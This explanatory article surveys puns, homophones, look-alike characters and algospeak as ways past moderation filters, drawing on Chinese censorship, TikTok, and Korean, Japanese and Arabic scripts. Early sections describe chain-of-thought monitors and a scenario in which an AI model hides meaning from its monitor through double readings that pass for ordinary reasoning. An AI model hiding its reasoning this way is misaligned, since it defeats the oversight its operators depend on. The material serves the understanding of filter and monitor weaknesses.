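# Puns, homophones and double readings as ways past safety filters and monitors

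## What is a double reading, and why can a filter miss it?

A double reading is a second meaning that a reader can find in a text by sounding it out, looking at the shapes of its characters, dividing it into words differently or interpreting it differently. Puns are the familiar kind. Double readings matter to online moderation, and now to AI safety, because software checks much of the text and may detect only one of the two meanings. People have taken advantage of this in jokes, restaurant reviews and political speech under censorship. Researchers also study whether AI models could hide things from whoever supervises them in a similar way.

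In a well-known case, Chinese internet users began to say that censors "harmonised" (和谐, héxié) the posts they deleted, after then-president Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society". Some forums then banned "harmony" as a keyword, according to a lexicon of Chinese online slang excerpted in China Books Review, and users wrote "river crab" (河蟹, héxiè) instead. The two words differ in speech only in the tone of the second syllable, but they share no written characters. A program that searches for 和谐 therefore misses a post that says 河蟹, while a Chinese reader sounds the word out, notices that a crab makes no sense in the context, and understands the complaint about censorship.

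### Writer, intended reader and checker

A case like this involves three parties. The writer produces the string. The intended reader is the person or model meant to recover the second meaning. The checker, which may be a filter or a monitor, examines the same string and decides whether to let it pass. A filter is software that checks a request, post or answer and can block or flag it. A monitor is a person or model that looks for misbehaviour in what an AI system writes and does.

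For a disguise to work, the intended reader has to recover the meaning and the checker has to miss it. The text should also look ordinary, since a checker that cannot decode a post can still hold it back for looking odd. These demands conflict, as real reviews show. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) gathered 7,744 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews of American businesses. Of these, 900 contained coded expressions, many of them complaints inside reviews that looked positive or neutral. The expression in the title starts from bù hǎo chī, "not tasty", which said quickly can sound like bào chī. Characters with that sound mean "newspaper" and "eat", and translating them literally gives the English phrase. A Chinese-speaking diner can retrace these steps, but a restaurant owner who reads only English sees a phrase that is obviously nonsense.

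Other reviewers used codes that were harder to spot. Some wrote 炒鸡 (chǎo jī, "fried chicken") for 超级 (chāo jí, "super"), which looks natural in a restaurant review. Wan and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to sort the reviews by type of code. Of the reviews it labelled as ciphers, meaning text with no clear literal sense, 84% were ciphers. Of those it labelled as ordinary words standing in for homophones, 48% were labelled correctly. The set held only 47 ciphers, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that codes are easier to identify when the text looks odd.

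The other tension is between being understood and staying hidden. Of the 184 distinct coded expressions in the collection, 111 appeared only once, and a few of these were hard even for the two native speakers who annotated the reviews. Wan and colleagues argue that a code spreads when people find it funny or easy to recognise, and that it hides less as it spreads. This has largely happened to river crab, and anyone, including a censor, can now look up the pun and its use as a verb in China Digital Times' glossary entry *River crab*.

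A censor who knows the pun may still not block it, though. Si, in *The Chinese Language as a Weapon*, quotes the novelist Yu Hua's view that officials could hardly ban it without outlawing the slogan they were promoting. Yet some forums did ban "harmony". This inconsistency probably arose because China had no single filter. Zuckerman (2009), in *China's complicated internet culture*, reports a test in which the researcher Rebecca MacKinnon tried to publish the same 108 potentially controversial posts on 15 Chinese blog services. One service blocked 60 of them and another blocked one. Some services searched for keywords, while others let posts appear and deleted them later. Whether a disguise gets past one filter may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will get past another.

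### The kinds of wordplay

A homophone is a word or character that sounds the same as another, or nearly the same, but is written differently or has a different meaning. "Rain", "reign" and "rein" are English examples, and héxiè is a near-homophone of héxié. The match can also run across word boundaries, as when "no pun in ten did" sounds like "no pun intended".

A pun uses a likeness in sound to make two meanings available at once. Many homophone spellings have only the intended meaning. For example, Chinese users write 灰常 (huīcháng), literally "grey often", for 非常 (fēicháng, "very"), and the surface text makes no sense. Whether the surface reading makes sense matters for a checker that weighs the whole sentence, but not for one that only looks up words.

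Characters that look alike can carry a blocked word past a filter. Players of World of Warcraft in China found that its chat blocked the word "freedom" (自由, zìyóu), so they wrote 目田 (mùtián, "eye-field"), which sounds nothing like it but differs by only one stroke in each character. Letters from different alphabets can also look alike, and the English word "scope" can be imitated entirely in Cyrillic letters. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard from the Unicode Consortium, which assigns computer codes to the world's characters, points out that a machine can easily tell any two character sequences apart, whereas people may find it very hard. A program that compares character codes therefore treats the two versions of "scope" as unrelated, even though a person reads them as the same word.

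Transliteration converts text from one script to another while roughly keeping the sound, whereas translation keeps the meaning. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Transliteration Guidelines* illustrate this with the name of a Tokyo district, しんばし, which translates as "new bridge" and transliterates as "shimbashi". Another standard system gives "sinbasi". The Russian for "Fabergé eggs" has at least three Latin spellings, depending on the system. So even a writer with no wish to hide anything can produce a spelling that a word list lacks.

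A code word relies on shared knowledge and need not sound or look like what it stands for. After the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in custody and the social network Weibo blocked his name, users mourned "Teacher Liu". Liu is one of the most common Chinese surnames, and pupils address their teachers this way, so software would struggle to separate posts about the dissident from posts about an actual teacher, as Si observes. The categories overlap, and an expression can move between them. "River crab" began as a homophone, but a user who has seen it often enough no longer needs to sound it out. It also has uses besides evasion. Nordin and Richaud (2014), in *Subverting official language and discourse in China*, treat the ironic reuse of official language as a habit both online and in conversation between friends, where no keyword filter applies.

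Disguised text is the broader term for text that a writer has respelled so that people can still read it but software may be unable to. Research papers also call it cloaked, perturbed or obfuscated text.

### How a disguise differs from encryption and steganography

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps to place wordplay among other ways of hiding a message. Its *encryption* entry describes transforming data into a form that conceals the original meaning. Anyone who intercepts an encrypted letter can see that it holds a secret, but needs the key to read it. The glossary's *steganography* entry covers communication that hides its own existence. The message travels inside a cover text, which looks innocent and gives an observer no reason to search it. A formal theory of steganography deals with how well an observer could tell a cover text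 with a message from one without.

Wordplay resembles steganography when the surface reading is natural, as in the fried chicken example, and is closer to a weak cipher when the surface reading is gibberish. It differs from both because it works only while the checker reads less well than the intended reader. A good cipher stays safe as long as its key is secret, even if an observer knows the method. Every speaker of the language already has what they need to decode a homophone, so better software can expose the hidden meaning without anyone revealing a key.

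### Word lists, classifiers and monitors

The simplest filter, a word list, compares a text with stored strings and acts on any match. It is fast and predictable, and its operator can say exactly why it blocked a post. But it matches characters regardless of meaning. An entry for "butt" will catch "butter" unless someone adds an exception, while a misspelling of the banned word goes through. Some lists ignore spaces and punctuation to catch words that a writer has broken up, but this can also create false matches where the end of one harmless word meets the start of the next.

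A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it. Because it can use the surrounding words, it may catch a disguise that appears on no list, or clear a text that a list would block. But it may miss a spelling unlike any in its examples. A small respelling can also complicate detection when the classifier is a language model, because it can change the tokens (pieces of text that are often parts of words) that the model receives.

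A chain-of-thought monitor instead checks the working that many AI models write out before they answer, called their chain of thought. The monitor, usually another model, looks for signs of misbehaviour that the final answer might not reveal, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The method depends on the monitor reading the words in the sense the model uses them, and a double reading would break that match.

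Two rates describe how well any of these checkers performs. The detection rate is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. A filter can detect all harm by blocking everything, or avoid all false alarms by blocking nothing. Wordplay forces the operator to accept more false alarms in order to detect more harm. A filter could catch "river crab" by blocking every homophone of every banned term, but researchers at Georgia Tech estimated in 2015, in a study that Si describes, that this would wrongly flag 20% of all daily posts on Weibo. The Unicode Consortium warns of the same problem with look-alikes. Testing whether a string has a twin in another alphabet is likely to flag many legitimate words, because Latin and Cyrillic letters resemble each other so often.

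Research papers often give a different pair of figures, recall and precision. Recall is another name for the detection rate. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were correctly flagged, and it is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate. Wan and colleagues asked five language models which reviews contained coded language. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest recall, at 92%, with a precision of 67%. If the test covered all 7,744 reviews, these figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 400 of the 6,844 uncoded ones, a false alarm rate of roughly 6%.

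The researchers searched specifically for coded reviews, so their collection contains an unusually high share of them. In the 5,391 restaurant reviews they read without such a search, they found 19, or 0.35%. At that rate, 10,000 reviews would contain about 35 coded ones. The model would catch about 32 of these and raise about 600 false alarms, so only about one flag in twenty would be right. The real share could be higher, because the search also brought in uncoded reviews that resembled coded ones and were presumably harder for the model to clear. Even so, when disguised messages are rare, a modest false alarm rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

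Detecting a disguised word also doesn't show whether it hides anything that matters. The most common coded expression in the collection, appearing 102 times, was 滴 (dī, "drip") in place of the everyday particle 的 (de). Writers use it to sound cute. A filter that treated every respelling as a sign of harm would mostly flag playful writing.

### Two different writers

In the first of two situations, a person disguises text to get it past a filter. The text may be meant for other people, as with "river crab", or for an AI model, in which case the person words a request so that the model interprets it correctly but the filter in front of the model does not. Both cases rely on a language that many people share, so researchers can collect examples, ask native speakers what they mean and measure how often a given filter misses them.

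In the second situation, an AI model is the writer and its monitor is the checker. The intended reader could be another model, another copy of the same model, or the model itself when it later draws on its own reasoning. No human needs to follow the text, so its two readings need not be linked by a likeness of sound or shape that a native speaker could point out. Investigators then have no obvious person to ask what the text means, and may have to infer a hidden meaning from what the model does next. The text may not have to look innocent either. A chain of thought that reads as gibberish still hides its content from the monitor, but it gives the people in charge a reason to stop the model and investigate, whereas reasoning that passes for ordinary work does not.

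## How have people used puns and respellings against automatic moderation?

People disguised posts from moderation software long before researchers asked whether AI models might hide things from their monitors. China has an unusually long public record of this because its regulators have announced several campaigns against wordplay and its internet users have argued back. TikTok users have since begun doing similar things in English, often for reasons that have little to do with politics.

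### The Grass Mud Horse

In early 2009 an anonymous hoax article on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, described a kind of alpaca called the Grass Mud Horse (草泥马, cǎo ní mǎ). The name sounds very similar to an obscene insult about the listener's mother, which has different tones and characters. The animal soon had its own songs, cartoons and soft toys. In the stories, its desert was being invaded by river crabs, which users had made a symbol for censorship. The joke let users swear in a way that a list of banned words would not catch, and also complain about the people who kept the list. Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction* excerpts an article by the writer Manya Koetse, who describes the animal as a rude gesture at the internet authorities that everyone understood.

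By March 2009 a children's song about the horse had drawn about 1.4 million viewers, according to the New York Times. That same month, managers of online forums received instructions not to promote the animal because the issue had reached "a political level". Censors later removed most of the essays and blog posts about it, and online shops relabelled their toys as ordinary alpacas. But people kept using the pun. During the 2022 protests against COVID-19 restrictions, people in Shanghai led live alpacas through the streets, where text filters could not block the reference.

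### The broadcasting order of 2014

The next official move came in November 2014, when China's press and broadcasting regulator told radio and television authorities to crack down on irregular Chinese, especially altered idioms. Branigan (2014), in *China bans wordplay in attempt at pun control*, reported that the regulator said wordplay broke the law on standard spoken and written Chinese, made cultural heritage harder to promote and could mislead the public, especially children. None of these reasons concerned hidden political messages, and the order applied to programmes and advertisements, not to online posts.

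David Moser, an academic in Beijing, thought the heritage argument was the most ridiculous part, because wordplay is so much a part of Chinese heritage. For example, people give newlyweds dates (zǎo) and peanuts (huāshēng) because the names together suggest zǎo shēng, "soon give birth". Even so, officials used the arguments about children and standard language again when they turned their attention to the internet.

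### Weibo's rule on "misspelled words"

On 13 July 2022, Weibo announced that it would act against users who spread harmful information through homophones, variant characters and other "misspelled words". The company promised more inspections, a better model for identifying keywords and incentives to use standard characters. It also asked users to report offenders. The announcement received over 180 million views.

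The rule, read literally, applied to playful misspellings only if they carried something harmful. But Weibo would decide what was harmful, and the timing suggests it had politics in mind. Customers of rural banks in Henan province had been protesting because they could not withdraw their money. Because "Henan" was heavily censored, some users wrote 荷兰 (Hélán, "Holland") for 河南 (Hénán). They then called the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, "Amsterdam" and the bank deposits "tulips".

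Only the first of these substitutions depends on sound. A filter that compared pronunciations could connect Holland with Henan, but not "tulips" with bank deposits. To understand "tulips", a reader has to know the Holland pun and then follow the Dutch theme. One homophone can therefore lead to a whole set of code words that a sound-based filter would miss.

Radio Free Asia's *China's Weibo bans sound-alike expressions used to evade censorship of banned words* quotes the political analyst Wu Zuolai, who thought Weibo's ban was probably a response to the bank protests and the earlier Shanghai lockdown. Wu also expected people to use homophones to mock the approaching Communist Party congress. This explanation is an outsider's inference, since Weibo itself spoke only of a civilised and healthy community.

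The sinologist Victor Mair predicted on Language Log that the censors would never keep up with users' creativity. A reader, Michael Watts, objected that they did not have to. They could work out what a post meant a week later and punish its writer, which would make other people more careful even though the filter had failed. Watts has a point, because a post that gets past the filter may still be there when an official who understands the pun reads it, so the disguise may not protect the writer.

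### The campaign of October 2024

On 11 October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign to standardise language online, part of a series of clean-ups called "Clear and Bright". The announcement, translated in Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*, listed distortions of sound, character shape and meaning, invented jargon, "bad memes" and the overuse of obscure expressions. This list covers most ways to create a double reading. The campaign concentrated on prominent places such as trending lists and home pages.

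The regulators said they wanted an online environment that would help minors grow up healthily. A commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned of a "hidden erosion" of young people's communication and values, according to a Guardian report carried by the Taipei Times. State media cited 雨女无瓜 (yǔ nǚ wú guā, "rainy girl without melons"), a jokey respelling of 与你无关 (yǔ nǐ wú guān, "none of your business") that conceals nothing political. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on 'unauthorized' use of language* also reported experts' view that the campaign was meant to curb younger users' slang and abbreviations.

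In *New campaign to 'standardise' use of language signals further clampdown* (2024), PEN International, an association that defends writers' freedom of expression, argued instead that the campaign would further restrict expression. It called on the government to stop using censorship to silence dissent. Its case rests largely on earlier censorship. In 2013 and 2017, for example, censors removed references to Winnie the Pooh after people began using the bear to mock President Xi Jinping.

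These accounts are compatible because a ban on "obscure expressions" can cover both a schoolchild's catchphrase and an allusion to the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. The melon example suggests that officials did care about ordinary slang, but it doesn't show that people can safely use puns to criticise the government.

Many users blamed the censors for the slang. China Digital Times archived replies to a Weibo post about the campaign, many of which disappeared within days. One user wrote that there were too many sensitive words, "so we use homophones instead". Another asked the platforms to publish their lists of blocked words first. A third complained that television subtitles put quotation marks around "dying" even in "dying of laughter". These are selected comments, so they cannot show what most users thought, but they suggest that word lists may lead people who don't know which words are safe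 to disguise more of them than they need to.

### The question about the flask

KPBS's *Don't get 'river-crabbed!'*, an opinion piece from the American broadcaster NPR, describes a Chinese blogger who asked how to clean a flask. The Mandarin word, which the piece spells xi-jing-ping, sounds like the name of China's president, Xi Jinping. Censors removed the question because they suspected the blogger was asking how to get rid of Xi.

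The Chinese term for a narrow-necked bottle, 细颈瓶 (xì jǐng píng), sounds similar to the president's name, 习近平 (Xí Jìnpíng). Radio Free Asia had reported in 2022 that people were using the bottle to refer to him, so censors probably knew the pun by then. But NPR did not identify the blogger or the platform, or give any evidence of how the censors reached their decision. It is also unclear whether the blogger was joking. Someone with a dirty flask might have written the same words, and a filter given only the question could not have distinguished a pun from a sincere request.

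### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Chinese authorities have published large enforcement totals since then, but apparently none for homophones. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*, translates an article by Zhuang Rongwen, a senior propaganda official, who counted more than 60 "Clear and Bright" operations between 2021 and 2025. They removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts. These figures cover every kind of banned content, so they are of little use for measuring wordplay.

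Later campaigns had other main targets. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) reported on one against pessimism and hostility that began in September 2025. Another, against the misuse of AI, had removed over 5.61 million pieces of content by September 2026. During that campaign, the Beijing authorities told platforms to improve their detection of new variants of banned material, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. "Variants" could include respellings, but the article does not mention them.

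China has also revised its language law. Wei (2025), in *Law on the Standard Spoken and Written Chinese Language (Revision)*, compares the old text with the version in force since 1 January 2026. The revised law makes standard Chinese the basic language of online programmes and games, and adds the cyberspace authorities to the bodies that can order corrections. It doesn't mention homophones or ordinary users' posts, so the student commentator Tan goes beyond the text in *China is At War With Its Own Words* by treating the revision as an attack on the coded slang of all Chinese internet users.

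Rules on content for minors may affect slang more directly. Xinhua's *China issues new rules classifying online content harmful to minors* (2026) reported that eight government departments issued them in January 2026. Since 1 March, platforms may not push certain material to minors, including videos that spread "undesirable" internet slang. Journalists who checked several platforms that month still found cartoons full of swearing that carried no warning.

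### Algospeak

English-speaking users call their version algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak". It consists of respellings, code words and emoji that people use because they expect that software would otherwise remove a post or show it to fewer people. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024), a column in the journal American Speech, lists seven types from earlier research on TikTok by two of its contributors, Kendra Calhoun and Alexia Fawcett. In plainer terms, they are roughly as follows.

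| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-letters | Symbols, numbers or emoji replace letters or words | "le$bian" for "lesbian" |
| Sound change | A familiar sound pattern turns up in a new place | "seggs" for "sex" |
| Word-building | An ordinary prefix or ending makes a new word | "unalive" for "kill" |
| Replacement | An existing word takes on a second meaning | "accountant" for "sex worker" |
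| Spoonerism | Two words swap their opening sounds | "woke smeed" for "smoke weed" |
| Reread spelling | Users read a set of initials as words | "leg booty" for "LGBT" |
| Matching pattern | A word of similar length, stress and sound stands in | "hydrophobic" for "homophobic" |

Users often combine these types, and software sometimes creates new code words by accident. A text-to-speech voice read "le$bian" aloud as "le dollar bean", and people adopted that as a new code word. Most of the methods are older than TikTok. Internet users were replacing letters with numbers in the days of bulletin boards, and spoonerisms are older still.

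For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug asked TikTok creators why they used algospeak. In June 2022 they compiled 70 examples of algospeak from news articles and social media, searched TikTok for each one and noted up to ten videos that used it in its coded sense. They contacted 198 creators and interviewed 19 of them, for half an hour on average. Fifteen were in the United States, two in the United Kingdom and two in Canada. The interviewees were aged 19 to 32 and had between 14,000 and about 554,000 followers. They posted about topics including sex education, LGBTQ+ life, books and comedy.

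The creators mostly said they were protecting videos they believed TikTok's rules allowed. They said its moderation ignored context, was random, missed real violations and treated marginalised groups unfairly. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed one for bullying after she wrote out the word "harassment", while videos in which she partly censored the word stayed up. Another believed TikTok had suppressed their video on LGBTQ+ issues ten times before an eleventh attempt reached the main feed.

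These accounts are better evidence of why creators respell words than of how TikTok's software works. Steen and colleagues did not test the moderation system, and one creator described the group's ideas about it as speculation. A video can also lose viewers for reasons unrelated to its wording. The sample leans towards harmless uses because the researchers excluded videos that showed graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism. The study is therefore good evidence that some people respell words to discuss permitted subjects, but it cannot show how common this is compared with attempts to hide abuse.

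### How a disguise becomes an ordinary word

A disguise can become so familiar that readers no longer have to work it out, as happened with "river crab". "Unalive" became popular through a 2013 Spider-Man cartoon in which Deadpool uses it to avoid saying "kill". TikTok users adopted it to get around moderation, and it is now also ordinary slang, according to Hughes and colleagues.

Moderators can learn an algospeak word the way everyone else does, by reading posts or the news stories that explain it. Most of the creators Steen and colleagues interviewed thought algospeak had reduced their problems, but many had also noticed TikTok's system learning the new words. One sex educator expected the system to eventually recognize that "seggs" meant "sex". Once a word is learned, users coin a replacement.

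Chinese block lists have grown in a similar way. By 2014 the researcher Jason Q. Ng had identified 64 censored terms related to Tiananmen. People call the massacre 六四 ("six-four") after its date, 4 June, and the censored terms included 陆肆, the same numbers in the characters banks use to prevent fraud. In 2018, when the Communist Party planned to abolish presidential term limits, Weibo blocked "boarding a plane" (登机, dēngjī), according to a report quoted on Language Log. The phrase sounds the same as "ascending the throne" (登基).

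Blocking a coined word such as "seggs" stops few innocent posts, because hardly anyone uses it for anything else, but blocking "boarding a plane" also stops posts about real flights. As users move from invented spellings to everyday words, each addition to the blocklist is likely to stop more innocent posts. The operator can accept those false alarms, let the code through or build a filter that considers context.

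People can also keep disguising words where no filter checks for them. Hughes and colleagues say that sites such as Tumblr do not monitor text, yet people there still replace letters with asterisks "just in case". One of the TikTok creators was surprised to see others disguising their posts about abortion rights, and doubted that TikTok was checking for the subject. A respelled word therefore shows that its writer feared moderation or was copying someone who did, but it is poor evidence that a filter was set to catch the word.

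### The same methods in different hands

The methods work for almost any subject. Black TikTok users respell words about race because they fear that moderators will mistake a discussion of racism for racism. Hughes and colleagues point out that people with racist views can use the same tricks. Steen and colleagues cite earlier research that found extremists using coded language to spread hate. Political dissidents also use it, as in the Henan protests. Other people only want to talk about illness or grief without losing their audience.

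People sometimes want to avoid human readers too. Supporters of the Palestinians post a watermelon emoji partly because opponents may search for more obvious words. The fruit has been a protest symbol since 1967, when Israel banned displays of the Palestinian flag.

Abusive and harmless writers may use the same spellings, so better decoding alone could make moderation worse for harmless writers. Steen and colleagues argue that TikTok's system learned what algospeak meant but still ignored context, so it began to restrict acceptable videos that had previously got through. They propose taking a video's subject into account when moderating it.

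A platform can also respond to a coded term with a warning or an offer of help. When the researchers searched TikTok for their 70 terms, three returned no videos, and TikTok instead showed a reminder of its rules or the number of a crisis line. Two of the three were puns on suicide, and the search for one of them brought up a helpline because TikTok had recognised the second meaning.

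## Why do some writing systems allow more disguises than others?

TikTok users who write "seggs" change a few letters and trust the reader to hear the word, while Chinese users who write "river crab" replace whole characters with other real ones. The scripts explain part of this difference. Fluent readers of any language match symbols to sounds, but they also fill in what the script leaves out and use context to choose between meanings. The more readers are used to doing this extra work, the more a writer can change before readers lose the meaning.

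### Chinese: many characters for one sound

Most Chinese characters stand for a single syllable and also carry a meaning. Mandarin has only about 1,300 different syllables, according to a count by the linguist San Duanmu cited in *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025). Thousands of characters share those syllables. The Cihai, a large Chinese dictionary, lists 149 characters for the syllable yì. This sharing causes little trouble in ordinary use because modern words average about two syllables, and the second usually shows which word the writer means.

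The word for "meaning", 意义 (yìyì), uses the syllable yì twice. If a writer can put any of the 149 characters pronounced yì in either position, the word has 149 × 149 = 22,201 possible spellings by sound, including the correct one. A computer could easily store them all, but the list would also block ordinary words such as 异议 ("objection") and 意译 ("free translation"), which sound exactly the same. Yì is an extreme case, but other syllables also produce long lists. With 20 characters per syllable, a two-syllable word has 400 spellings, and a list covering 1,000 such words needs 400,000 entries, most of which nobody will ever type.

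Few of the 22,201 spellings would work as disguises. Many of the 149 characters are so rare that most people could not pronounce them. A reader who knew 30 of them could sound out 30 × 30 = 900 spellings, but would still have to work out which yìyì the writer meant. In a sentence about the yìyì of life, the word is clearly "meaning". After méiyǒu ("have no"), the same sound could mean that something was pointless or that nobody objected. Writers also tend to use the characters their typing software suggests. Many type a word's sound in pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, and choose from a menu that puts common words first.

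Chinese writers can change more than the sound of a word to disguise it. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes eight kinds of change and uses them to build CNTP, a test set of disguised abusive posts. Four native speakers rated how easily they could understand the altered sentences, from 1 (completely unreadable) to 5 (fully readable). The table gives the average rating for each kind, with harmless examples.

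| Change | Example | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional character for simplified | 乐 ("happy") → 樂 | 4.5 |
| Full pinyin | 大人 ("grown-up") → da ren | 4.4 |
| Homophone | 非常 ("very") → 灰常 | 4.2 |
| Emoji | 苹果 ("apple") → 🍎 | 3.9 |
| Changed order | 计算 ("calculate") → 算计 ("scheme") | 3.8 |
| Look-alike character | 池 ("pond") → 也 ("also") | 3.7 |
| Split character | 树 ("tree") → 木又寸 | 3.5 |
| Pinyin initials | 生日 ("birthday") → sr | 3.5 |

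The ratings are probably higher than they would be for disguises in general, because the researchers discarded sentences that scored below 3 and changed fewer than 30% of the characters on average, which left readers plenty of context.

Traditional characters worked best, probably because many readers already know both the traditional and simplified forms. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use traditional ones. The pronunciation and grammar stay the same, but a computer stores 乐 and 樂 as different characters.

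Splitting a character works because many characters consist of parts that are characters themselves. The three parts of 树 mean "wood", "again" and "inch". They stand side by side in the original, so a reader can recombine them. Characters whose parts sit one above the other should be harder to read when split, since text usually runs horizontally.

Pinyin initials keep only the first letter of each syllable, so they lose the most information. Yang and colleagues point out that "sr" could stand for "birthday" (shēngrì) or for a violent phrase with the same initials. Full pinyin without tone marks is less ambiguous, but "da ren" can still mean "grown-up" or "to hit someone".

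Taiwanese internet users combined many of these methods in Martian script (火星文, huǒxīng wén), which spread with Chinese typing software and online games. The name probably comes from the 2001 Hong Kong comedy Shaolin Soccer, in which one character tells another to go back to Mars. In Martian script, 一個人的時候 ("when one is alone") can become ㄧㄍ人ㄉ時候. The symbols ㄧ, ㄍ and ㄉ come from bopomofo, a phonetic alphabet used in Taiwan, and each gives the sound or opening sound of the character it replaces. "Thank you" can become 3Q, because "three" is sān in Mandarin and "sān Q" sounds roughly like the English phrase.

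In 2006, Taiwan's university entrance exam asked candidates to interpret some Martian expressions. After complaints, the exam body agreed to leave them out of future exams. Teenagers in mainland China took up the style around 2008, and users found that it helped posts get past keyword filters. In 2020, people used it to share information that censors were removing about Ai Fen, a doctor in Wuhan.

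### Korean: letters inside blocks

Korean writers group the letters of their alphabet, Hangul, into square blocks, one for each syllable. Each block has an opening consonant, a vowel and sometimes a closing consonant or consonant cluster. For example, 한 (han) contains ㅎ (h), ㅏ (a) and ㄴ (n). Modern Hangul has 19 opening consonants, 21 vowels and 28 closing options (27 consonants or clusters, or none). This allows 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 blocks, many of which appear in no ordinary word. Changing one letter in a block usually produces another well-formed block.

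Many of these changes barely affect the sound. Several Korean consonants come in sets of three, such as ㄱ (plain), ㅋ (with a puff of air) and ㄲ (tense), and a reader can easily hear one as another. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, give the example of 한국인 여러분 ("all you Koreans") written as 헌쿡인 열어분. In the first word, the first block has a different vowel and the second has ㅋ in place of ㄱ. In the second word, ㄹ has moved from the start of the second block to the end of the first, which doesn't change the pronunciation because Korean speakers carry a closing consonant over to a following vowel. The researchers compare the effect to writing "krazy kat" for "crazy cat".

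Korean syllable blocks can also look alike. Koreans jokingly write 댕댕이 for 멍멍이 ("doggy") because 댕 and 멍 have similar outlines, although they sound different (daeng and meong). A filter that compared only sounds would miss the connection.

Readers can also understand Korean with missing spaces or syllables in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues explain that Korean spacing has varied historically and that people tend to read syllable by syllable. Korean also attaches particles to words to mark their role in the sentence, which helps readers find where words end. One example in the paper scrambles the syllables of a Korean phrase meaning "a trip abroad after a long time", much like writing "fnuny sentnece" in English.

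The researchers took many of their patterns from real reviews on travel sites. One respelled phrase means roughly "only Koreans can recognise", so the writer apparently wanted only fellow speakers to understand, like the Chinese-speaking diners who left coded reviews of American restaurants. To check that the changes preserved meaning, Lee and colleagues asked three native speakers to restore 500 disguised sentences from KOTOX, their Korean dataset. Each sentence combined two to four kinds of change. Their restored versions averaged 82 out of 100 for matching the original character sequences and 96 for similarity in meaning, so the speakers evidently understood the sentences even when they did not restore every letter.

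### Japanese: many sounds for one character

Chinese often has many characters for one sound, whereas in Japanese, which borrowed its kanji from Chinese, a single character often has several sounds. *YOMI-Bench* (Mibayashi, Takamura and Yanaka, 2026) reports that 1,333 of the 2,136 kanji on the official everyday-use list, or 62%, have two or more readings, and cites an estimate of about 10% for characters in Chinese. The kanji 覚 is read kaku in "awakening" (覚醒, kakusei), obo in "memorise" (覚える, oboeru) and sa in "wake up" (覚める, sameru). Even the character for "one" can be read ichi, itsu or hito, according to *JSUT corpus* (2017), a paper about a collection of recorded Japanese speech.

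Japanese also has no spaces between words, so readers have to decide where each word ends. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (2026) gives the example 米原発. A reader who divides it after the first character gets bei-genpatsu, "American nuclear power plant", while one who divides it after the second gets maibara-hatsu, "departing from Maibara", a Japanese city. Both readings use the same unaltered characters, so a program that restored altered characters would have nothing to change.

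Numbers offer even more choices. Japanese speakers use digits to spell words in a kind of wordplay called goroawase. Tresnasari (2017), in *Pola Pembentukan Goroawase (Permainan Kata Bahasa Jepang)*, lists native Japanese, Chinese-derived and English readings for each digit, and finds that people usually keep only the first short syllable of a reading. This is how 4649 comes to spell yoroshiku, a greeting that means roughly "best regards":

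- 4 gives yo, a native reading
- 6 gives ro, from the Chinese-derived roku
- 4 gives shi, a Chinese-derived reading
- 9 gives ku, also Chinese-derived

The two fours in 4649 have different sounds. Tresnasari's table has four readings for 4, three for 6 and four for 9, so without any shortening, 4649 could be read in 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 192 ways. A Japanese reader will recognise the greeting at the end of a friendly message, but will see an ordinary number on a price tag.

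This flexibility makes the puns easier to invent but sometimes harder to decode. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Japanese numero-mnemonics* notes that both 0 and 8 can stand for wa, so people may confuse them. Familiar puns avoid this problem because readers already know the intended reading. The builders of the Tokyo Skytree, for instance, made it 634 metres tall so that the number could be read as Musashi, the old name for the area.

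Japanese teenagers also used number puns to get around the limits of a device rather than a filter, since their pagers could display only digits. According to the technology site Gizmodo, 14106 meant ai shiteru, "I love you". The 1 looks like the letter I, whose English name sounds like ai. The 4 gives shi, the 10 gives te from English "ten", and the 6 gives ru from roku. The code relies on the shape of the 1 and the sound of the other numbers.

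### Arabic: missing vowels, missing dots and Latin letters

Standard Arabic writing usually leaves out short vowels, so readers supply them. Writers can add them as small marks above or below the letters, but in most newspapers only about 2–3% of words carry any, according to *Restoring Arabic vowels through omission-tolerant dictionary lookup* (2019).

Many Arabic letters share a basic shape and differ only in the number and position of their dots. At the start or in the middle of a word, for example, the letters for b, t, th, n and y look the same without their dots. Alomari, Ahmad and Al-shaibani (2026), in *Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness*, count 19 shapes for the 28 letters when the dots are removed. Early manuscripts had no dots, and people could still read them. Dots came into use after the rise of Islam, when non-native speakers began to take an interest in the religion.

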